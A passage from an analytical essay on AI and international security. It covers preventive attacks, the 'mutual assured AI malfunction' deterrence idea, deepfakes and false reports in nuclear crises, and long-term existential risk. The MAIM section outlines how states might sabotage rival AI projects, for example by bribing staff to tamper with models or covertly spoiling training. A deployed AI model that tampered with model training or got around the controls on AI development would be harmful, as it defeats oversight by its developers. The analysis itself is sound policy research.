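| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and approached Moscow about joint action | No attack; first Chinese test in October 1964 |
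| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Iraq pursued a bomb in secret |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | No military retaliation and no known rebuilding |
| Iran, from about 2010 | Sabotage with Stuxnet, then Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 | Delays, missile attacks by Iran and another war in 2026 |

Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

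The attackers in these cases struck only weaker states that had no nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union and China. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out. The United States and China are both nuclear powers today, so this record suggests they would show restraint.

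These cases are few, however, and the stakes may not be comparable. American leaders could tolerate a Chinese bomb because they kept their own. If they believed a rival's AI would leave them defenceless, they might accept more risk to stop it. The attacks on Iraq and Iran also show that bombing a programme may only delay it or drive it into hiding.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that the fear of a rival's AI could lead to deterrence instead of war. Their subject is superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. The argument runs roughly as follows:

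1. States expect that a rival with sole control of a superintelligence would dominate them, or would lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. They can detect a project of this kind before it succeeds.
3. They can sabotage it.
4. Each state therefore expects its own bid for dominance to fail, and does not make one.

A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning with spying. It might then bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with a model, or have hackers quietly spoil its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of data centres, then bomb the centres themselves, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

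Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last proposal copies the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects from the recommendation to help them do it. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.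 The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

These are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by 10 percentage points would reduce the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by 10 points would increase it to 39 per cent.

### Can states see a rival's project and stop it?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on AI companies is easy, and that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than they acknowledge.

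A spy who reads a company's messages may not learn how capable its next model will be, since the company often doesn't know either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, makes this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It adds that developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training ends, so a spy's accurate report could soon be out of date.

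Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it can tell when its rival has crossed a line, and it would need the inspections to tell.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it does not show that deterrence would work under poor visibility.

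*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but governments that fear sabotage have good reason to hide their progress.

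Data centres are easier to find than to eliminate. The largest cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily bury them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions. Data centres can also become targets in wars unrelated to an AI race, as when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

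Stopping a whole country's AI development would be much harder than damaging a few buildings. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks also have limits. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

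If a country doubles its computing capacity every year, an attack that destroys half of it would set the country back one year, assuming capacity keeps doubling afterward. Destroying seven eighths would set it back three years. The attacker might settle for a delay if it only needed time to catch up, but it would have to keep attacking to hold its rival back permanently.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

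A threat that only delays or destroys a project may not stop a state from starting one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state is about as badly off halting a project as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way.

Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and a rival has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state should go ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to make the expected gain negative, or more than 99 per cent of the time if success were worth 1,000. MIRI therefore thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on threats of wider punishment, which are much more likely to lead to war.

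Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would also know that its intentions were hostile.

That last inference is unreliable, because a company has innocent reasons to protect its models. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want better security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Yet Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rival governments can still monitor AI laboratories. Security weak enough to let foreign spies in easily will also make it easier for criminals to steal the models.

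States would also have to know what they must not do. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion".

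MIRI thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and a state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between such a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

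But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while the automation of research inside a company happens gradually and out of sight. A state can deter an attack without saying exactly how much damage it will tolerate, but deterring an activity is harder if neither side can tell whether it has begun. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of them in one place. Outsiders could monitor this more easily, but the restriction would also delay useful AI.

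The victim might also retaliate. The United States might deter China from attacking its data centres by promising a severe response, in which case MAIM would fail. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects that an effective threat of retaliation would have to be more severe than tit-for-tat damage to the attacker's AI industry. He also warns that cyberattacks and sabotage may be hard to trace.

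Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on tracing attacks, because a state that expects sabotage will be cautious whoever is responsible. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which stops a project without waiting for an attack. However, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A government in a confrontation could therefore mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, as it could with a fault in a nuclear command system.

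### Would the first state to build it stay ahead?

All this matters much less if being first brings only a brief advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could easily neutralise its opponents' defences and remain dominant. The paper contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much human work without ending the competition between sovereign states.

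The case for lasting dominance rests on AI's ability to speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take one year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old speed. The leading state might also use its better AI to design weapons, or to sabotage the follower before it could catch up.

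The evidence so far suggests that rivals can catch up quickly. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, about four months after OpenAI previewed a comparable model, o1. The Soviet Union took about four years to match the first American atomic bomb, and the United States did not use its monopoly to subdue the Soviets.

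However, a small gap offers limited reassurance, because the dominance argument is that a small gap would suddenly start to matter more. Past gaps are a poor guide to what would happen if AI did nearly all AI research. China could narrow the gap by stealing a finished model, but Delaney notes that China has fewer advanced chips and might be unable to compete even with the same software.

A third view is that the outcome depends on how well a country puts AI to use. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller expects it to take more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into major economies and armed forces. He suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to make better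 use of the technology, and would then have more reason to spy on American companies than to attack them. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that national AI strategy should make resilience and risk management central.

Nuclear weapons limit the value of an AI lead even if the lead lasts. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population. Its nuclear weapons make it largely safe from invasion, despite America's enormous lead in military power. A richer and cleverer opponent would face the same deterrent unless it could destroy those weapons in one strike, and Fearon considers such a strike very unlikely to work reliably.

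Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. If deterrence held, the winner of the race could do better in proxy wars, where nuclear powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. The loser would have less influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. If deterrence seemed about to fail, states might build dead-hand systems or authorize more officers to launch nuclear weapons, despite the added risk of an accidental war.

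### What leaders believe

As with a first strike in a crisis, the decision to go to war depends on what leaders believe. In the two-period example, suppose a leader is unsure whether AI will raise the rival's odds of winning from 20 to 90 per cent or leave them unchanged. If the leader thinks the chance of a rise is one in two, war is worthwhile only if its cost is below about 0.12, compared with 0.43 when the leader is certain of the rise. If the leader thinks the chance is below about 32 per cent, war is never worthwhile. A persuasive intelligence briefing could move a leader across that threshold even if the rival's AI had not changed.

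*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines which conditions would increase the pressure for a preventive attack. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises with a similar result, in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively. These participants may have held other views that made them more aggressive, and proposing a response in an exercise is easier than ordering a real one.

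Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also makes MAIM less likely to restrain the United States. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want to make China more worried about American superintelligence. If that worked, it could also encourage an attack.

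Reassurance would be safer if it were believable. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could enforce that promise once it had an overwhelming advantage, so the commitment problem would return. Delaney considers whether developers could build the promise into the AI by instructing it never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would need a way to verify that the rule was in place and worked, and Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly.

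A state can also prepare to survive a rival reaching AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who gets there first. In the two-period example, this would lower the rival's chance of winning a later war. If that chance fell from 90 to 40 per cent, the declining state would have no reason to fight, even if it didn't trust its rival at all.

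## Can false information turn a crisis into a nuclear one?

False information could turn a crisis into a nuclear one, most plausibly by leading people to believe a mistaken warning or doubt a genuine reassurance. No false report has yet led anyone to use nuclear weapons, but some have reached a defence minister, a prime minister and troops preparing to board a ship. AI clearly caused the error only in the ship case.

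| Case | Source of the false information | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and Israel, 2016 | Invented news story | None known |
| Hawaii missile alert, 2018 | Employee's mistake during a drill | None |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | False news reports, video-game footage, deepfakes | Made some of the material |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Chatbot's mistake | Caused the error |
| Iranian general's "nuclear vow", August 2026 | Invented quotation | Made the accompanying picture |
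| Ukrainian and Russian alert apps, November 2026 | Hacking | None reported |

A damaged information environment could affect a nuclear decision in three ways. False reports could mislead leaders or their staff, public anger could make compromise too politically risky for leaders, or rivals could stop believing each other's true signals. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) describes three similar hypothetical scenarios by the security analyst Herb Lin.

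### How a fake makes a false alarm more convincing

Leaders judge a warning partly by what else seems to be happening. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000, and that satellites are 1,000 times as likely to report an attack when one is under way as when none is. A satellite warning would then raise the chance of an attack to about 9%. But if a convincing fake video of a rival declaring war had already raised the leader's estimate to 1 in 100, the same warning would raise it to about 91%. Ground radars could help check the warning, though in this example they would miss one real attack in a hundred.

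| Leader's estimate of the chance of attack | Ordinary day | After the fake video |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 0.01% | 1% |
| After a satellite warning | 9% | 91% |
| After radars then detect nothing | 0.1% | 9% |

The satellite warning is equally reliable in both columns, but the fake makes a probable false alarm look like an attack. The radars correct most of this mistake, but they can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, some minutes after the satellites detect its launch. A leader who has to decide before then won't have the radar data.

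In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Dumbacher fears that an American leader who has watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. This is more plausible than a video starting a nuclear war by itself, because there would be a real launch for sensors to detect.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone, and Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes from his phone. Officials who verify a warning also look at social media and foreign news for context, so a fake could affect both the initial alarm and the attempt to verify it. Dumbacher's real examples are two deepfakes, neither of which is known to have fooled a government. One from 2022 showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and one from 2023 showed Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation.

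### Human control with bad information

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Their study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, grew out of a concern that keeping a human in control of nuclear decisions may be necessary but not sufficient, because the human may rely on false information. Some interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information".

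An enemy could use false information to try to provoke a mistaken retaliation or make the president doubt reports of a real attack. The enemy could also spread doubt about whether American forces were ready, reliable or loyal, which would add to the pressure on the president to act early.

One interviewee worried about briefings written by language models. A detailed, polished report normally suggests that several people have thought carefully about it, but a model can produce one instantly. The study also warns that enemies could use personal data to deceive or harass large numbers of people with nuclear duties through private messages. In the experiments on political issues, personal details did little to make AI more persuasive, but impersonating an officer's spouse or commander is a different technique and may work better.

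The interviews are useful for identifying possible dangers, but not for estimating how likely they are. Shaw and colleagues present a range of views rather than a consensus, and they also list greater confidence in attack warnings as a possible benefit of new technology.

Something similar to the interviewee's worry about polished briefings happened during the Iran war. An analyst at a US special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

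The intelligence report indicated that the Chinese ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says American forces prepared to intercept it, citing a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Military aircraft were already in the air, but the boarding did not take place. It might have led to a clash with China, though boarding a ship is still far from deciding to use nuclear weapons. The false information did not come from an enemy trying to deceive anyone, and the report's standard format may have made a chatbot's guess look like the work of trained analysts.

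Deliberate fakes also misled experienced military planners in a NATO experiment in late 2025. The planners received accurate reports along with a deepfake news video about a fictional region. They repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action because of the video, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. This account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fakes and sells software to detect them. To confirm the result, independent researchers would need to repeat the test with a second group that doesn't see the video.

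### How invented stories reach leaders

Even a crudely faked story can reach a senior official. In December 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan sent troops to Syria. The story named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister, but Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then publicly called the story fictitious.

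Asif's reply was a public reminder of Pakistan's arsenal, and there is no sign that either country prepared its nuclear forces. But he responded to a supposed nuclear threat before anyone had confirmed that it was real. The two countries have no diplomatic relations, which made it harder to check privately.

Ten years later, a similar fabrication travelled further. On the morning of 5 August 2026, an anonymous Indian account on X claimed that the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had vowed never to give up his country's nuclear-weapon ambitions. Myers, Bergman and Fassihi traced the claim's route in *How false nuclear claim about Iran ricocheted from India to Washington*. A prominent Israeli account repeated the quotation, and a television channel posted it half an hour later. Less than three hours after that, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used it in a speech. The American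 ambassador to the United Nations also reposted it.

Each repetition made the claim look better supported, although every version came from the same source. Nobody has established who invented the quotation, and the only part that Myers and colleagues describe as AI-generated is a cartoonish mushroom cloud. Netanyahu had long argued that Iran wanted a bomb, so the quotation may have given him a useful line for his speech without changing his mind. The timing was still dangerous, because Trump had halted attacks on Iran three days earlier to give peace talks a chance.

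The Iran war also produced much fabricated footage, some of it made with AI. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) lists recycled images and video-game scenes alongside AI-generated combat. According to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, the British charity Full Fact found at least 20 widely shared false or misleading items, and much of the misinformation was older footage. BBC Verify found that AI-made war footage and fabricated satellite images had drawn hundreds of millions of views. These view counts indicate how many people the fakes could have misled, but not whether any commander acted on them.

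### When the public wants revenge

Even leaders who know a story is false may have to deal with a public that believes it. In the earlier bargaining example, two states disputed territory worth 100, and both preferred a deal to war if it gave the challenger between 30 and 70. Now suppose false atrocity stories have made both publics so angry that signing any deal would be as bad for each leader as losing territory worth 25.

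If both publics are angry, the challenger needs at least 55 and the defender will give no more than 45, so no deal is possible. If only the defender's public is angry, the two sides can still agree on anything between 30 and 45. The danger is therefore greatest when false stories anger both publics, even if neither government believes them.

Some of these conditions were present during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Indian television channels falsely reported that India had destroyed Karachi's port and that Pakistani cities had fallen. A deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of aircraft. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons, why AI regulation can't wait* describes the two countries watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths", but ordinary false reporting and video-game footage also mattered.

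The two governments agreed to stop fighting after four days, and there is no public evidence that the false stories affected nuclear decisions. False claims of victory may make it easier to stop, because each public can believe that its own side won. They are more dangerous early in a fight, when they can lead people to expect further success or provoke the other side into disproving them.

Seger describes a related chain of events in one of the four crises that experts imagined for the 2026 Demos study. Deepfakes make a minority community look responsible for a far-right chemical attack, and people take violent revenge. In another, a hostile state spreads exaggerated stories about British banks, and small but real thefts then look like proof of a cover-up. People stop believing official reassurances and withdraw their money. The other two concern corrupted legal records and a foreign power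 that cuts off essential digital services.

None of these exercises involved nuclear weapons, but the chemical attack could become an international crisis if the deepfakes blamed a foreign government instead. The leader of the attacked country would then face demands for retaliation before investigators had identified the culprit.

### True signals that nobody believes

In a crisis, states try to reassure as well as threaten each other. A leader might think there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is about to attack, and then see footage of the rival's troops returning to base. If such footage appears 90 per cent of the time when the rival is standing down and 30 per cent of the time when it plans to attack, the leader's estimate should fall to 18 per cent. If fabrication becomes so easy that an attacker would release such footage 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to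 37 per cent.

In the earlier example of crisis stability, striking first became the better choice above 30 per cent. Genuine footage would bring this leader below that threshold in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, the rival might really be standing down but be unable to prove it with a video.

Ordinary people already dismiss true images from wars. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reports in *The first AI war* that after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, some social media users wrongly said a real photograph of a body in rubble in Tehran came from Syria. Governments have better ways to check. A state with its own satellites can watch bombers return to their usual bases, which is much harder to fake than a speech. A state that depends on commercial or allied images has less protection against false information.

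Government lies also make true warnings less believable. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that spreads radioactive material. Drollette reports that another contributor, Polina Sinovets, thinks Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare an excuse for using a tactical nuclear weapon. In her account, he wanted to protect 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops as they withdrew from Kherson.

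Russia's defence minister phoned several NATO counterparts with the accusation. Western governments rejected it, and international inspectors invited by Ukraine found no evidence. The calls let Western officials answer directly, but they also gave Russia another way to spread the claim. If Russia later had real evidence of such a plot, others would be less likely to believe its warning.

### Where the safeguards are weakest

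The strongest protection is that false public information does not usually enter military warning systems. On 13 January 2018, after months of nuclear threats between the United States and North Korea, Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a phone alert about an incoming missile. An employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, but the military, whose own sensors had detected no missile, did not respond as if there were one.

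Separate systems also limited the damage on 1 November 2026, when hackers sent fake alerts through a Ukrainian air-raid app. Cybernews' *Hackers send fake nuclear attack alerts in Ukraine and Russia* reports that they sent 122 alerts in about seven minutes, some warning of a nuclear attack. Similar messages appeared on a Russian government app hours later. CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked* reports that Ukraine's air force denied the alerts within 15 minutes and that the Ukrainian app had no connection to military command.

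A rival might still react to the public's response. If North Korean officials had seen Americans hurrying to shelters in 2018, they could have suspected that the United States was about to attack and that it expected retaliation. Military sensors in Hawaii would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

Professional analysts are another check, if they know where their information came from. Like Shanahan, Dumbacher wants officials to disclose when they use AI, as the American agency that analyses satellite imagery already does. The incident with the Chinese ship shows why disclosure has to cover a chatbot's interpretation as well as fabricated images. Disclosure won't help much if a president trusts a video on his phone more than an intelligence report.

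A direct call can correct a misunderstanding quickly if the other side answers and is believed. On 10 May 2025, Indian and Pakistani military commanders agreed over a hotline to stop fighting. Dumbacher points out that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China refused a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

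All these checks take time. Dumbacher suggests requiring that intelligence officers have time to validate the information before a president orders a launch, and that the president consult congressional leaders before any first strike. She argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after being hit.

India and Pakistan would have the least time to identify a false report. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but a shorter-range missile could travel between the two countries in roughly ten minutes or less. Even a correction as quick as Ukraine's response to the fake alerts would come too late. Neither country has a network of warning satellites like America's, so each would have fewer independent sensors to check a report against. Both have traditionally stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles,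 which makes a launch within minutes unlikely in peacetime. That protection would disappear if a false report led either country to start assembling its weapons, which would also give the other a real reason for alarm.

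## Why treat these as long-term problems?

Epistemic security and strategic stability are long-term problems mainly because the damage could be permanent and the remedies take a long time to build. The damage itself could come soon, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war this year.

"Long-term" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. A harm can arrive late, as when melting ice floods a coast in 2150. A harm can also last a long time, whenever it begins. A species that dies out tomorrow will still be extinct in a thousand years. Or the remedy can take a long time, as when a country that will be short of doctors in ten years has to start training students now. Only late arrival is a reason to wait, and a slow remedy is a reason to start early.

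Four arguments for giving these problems long-term priority rely on different meanings.

| Argument | Harm arrives late | Harm lasts | Remedy is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could change society durably | Possibly | Yes | Not essential |
| Societies need more epistemic security as dangers grow | Yes | Not essential | Yes |
| Present AI raises existential risk | Not essential | Yes | Not essential |
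| Weapons and institutions outlast their assumptions | Yes | Not essential | Yes |

### Changes that would not have happened anyway

The broadest argument is that AI could have lasting effects on how well states cooperate, who holds power, what people know and what they value. Each effect could be good or bad. For example, AI might help rivals check that each is keeping an arms agreement, or it might give one of them a reason to break it.

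An action can have a large effect that doesn't last, because something similar might have happened anyway. If Thomas Edison had never worked on the light bulb, Joseph Swan and others would have produced electric light at about the same time. So although electric light has made a great difference to the twenty-first century, Edison's own work on it had little lasting effect.

Much of the harm described in earlier sections fails this test. The persuasive effect of a conversation with AI mostly disappears within months, and a company that withholds a deepfake tool may only delay its arrival. A nuclear war that might have been avoided and a government that nobody can remove both pass. The argument therefore applies to particular outcomes, but not to everything AI does to politics or the news.

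### The rising threshold

Seger argues that a society needs a minimum level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to the dangers it faces. If those dangers grow, the minimum rises, and a society can fall below it without getting any worse at handling information. She does not claim that epistemic security is especially bad today or will get much worse.

Vaccination provides a simple example. Suppose 70 per cent of people trust the health authorities enough to take a vaccine that completely prevents infection. If each patient would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the outbreak shrinks once the vaccinated share exceeds

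1 − 1/R.

For a disease with an R of 3, the threshold is 67 per cent, so the outbreak shrinks. With an R of 5, the threshold is 80 per cent, and the same level of trust is not enough. AI could make the second case more likely if it helped someone design a more infectious virus.

Seger uses a 2017 incident to show that people can panic without a real crisis. Two men shouted at each other on a London Underground platform at Oxford Circus, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers fled. False reports of gunfire spread on Twitter, and people were already nervous because the official terrorist threat level was "severe". Seger also warns that a disinformation campaign about one danger could distract officials from another, so a society might fail to prepare for a threat it never noticed.

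However, the threshold doesn't always rise. Cleaner air in schools protects children whatever their parents believe, and a few space agencies could deflect an asteroid without first persuading the public. The argument holds only if new dangers grow faster than such protections. Nobody has measured the threshold or how close any society is to it, so a rising threshold is plausible but not established.

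The case for starting early is strong because public trust is slow to repair. Seger reports that only 43 per cent of Britons consider their government trustworthy, and a health ministry can't change that in the first week of an epidemic. Rebuilding local newspapers and teaching people to judge sources would take years.

### Present AI as a risk factor

The usual example of an existential risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but it could make a worse catastrophe more likely by leading to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can also be a risk factor without reaching human-level intelligence.

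Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the routes from existing AI to existential catastrophe. In one, competition over AI increases tension between states, which makes nuclear war more likely and takes money and attention away from other dangers. In another, false information on social media weakens the response to pandemics and climate change. Rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of risk in the diagram, more than any other effect of AI, though they call such comparisons "speculative at best". The diagram has no direct line from social media to nuclear war, but the false reports that have reached ministers suggest that it should have one.

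AI's effect on existential risk through nuclear war is hard to measure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year and AI raises it to 0.6 per cent. Over a century, the chance of at least one war rises from 39 to 45 per cent. AI would then add about 0.3 percentage points of existential risk if one in 20 such wars permanently ruined humanity's prospects, but only about 0.006 points if one in 1,000 did.

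Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so the argument indicates the direction of the effect but gives almost no idea of its size. Still, a six-percentage-point rise in the chance of nuclear war would be a reason to act even for someone who cared only about people alive today.

### Submarines and other old assumptions

Governments often have to choose weapons that they will use for decades. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and whose value depends on being hard to find.

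The paper supposes that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 sensing would have advanced by a century, to the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last submarine would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires, which implies retirement in about 2080.

A tenfold speedup is very large, but smaller ones would also matter. If progress speeds up by a factor of k in 2030, sensing will take 50/k years to reach the level previously expected in 2080.

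| Speed of progress from 2030 | Year sensing reaches the level once expected in 2080 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2080 |
| 1.5 times | 2063 |
| Twice | 2055 |
| Ten times | 2035 |

A country that knows how to build a sensor still has to put thousands of them at sea, and AI could also help designers make submarines quieter. Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science, or whether it will. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the view that AI will speed up science dramatically.

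The planning argument holds despite these doubts because it requires only a reasonable chance that the old assumptions will fail. A navy could respond by leaving room for new equipment, ordering submarines in smaller batches, or keeping other weapons that can survive an attack. All of these cost money, and a country can also end up worse off by preparing for a technology that never arrives.

Institutions have the same problem. The practice of letting an American president order a nuclear launch alone dates from the 1940s, before intercontinental missiles or deepfakes existed.

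### How the harm could last

The deaths in a nuclear war would be permanent, but civilisation might recover. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests (nuclear winter), and in the worst case the famine might cause human extinction. If humanity survived, recovery would depend on who was left to help. The rest of Japan helped Hiroshima rebuild, but the survivors of a war that destroyed most large cities on several continents would have far fewer people to help them.

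AI could make entrenched rule last by removing the usual ways of ending it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A ruler with automated surveillance and forces would need fewer of them.

A regime can be locked in without being invincible. In an invented example, a dictatorship with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the regime's chance of lasting that long would rise to 61 per cent. But AI might instead help the opposition or a disloyal general.

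Foreign rivals can also end a long period of stability. Japan's Tokugawa government kept the country largely closed for more than two centuries, but collapsed within 15 years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. A world government would face no such pressure. Competition between states therefore protects against the lasting harm a bad government could do, but it also makes war more likely, which can do lasting harm too.

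A population could also lose the ability to notice and correct its own errors. Doctors bled their patients for around two thousand years, partly because few systematically compared how patients did with and without the treatment. AI could make such comparisons much easier. But it could also strengthen a false belief if everyone consulted systems trained on other users' opinions, as in the simulations by Qiu and colleagues.

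Errors about morality or the distant effects of a policy could last longest, because they are hard to test. A society that can't recognise its mistakes will also find it harder to avoid a war or remove a bad government.

### Collapse or irrelevance

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe without suddenly seizing power. In what the paper calls an "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. A "decisive" risk, in contrast, comes from a single overwhelming event.

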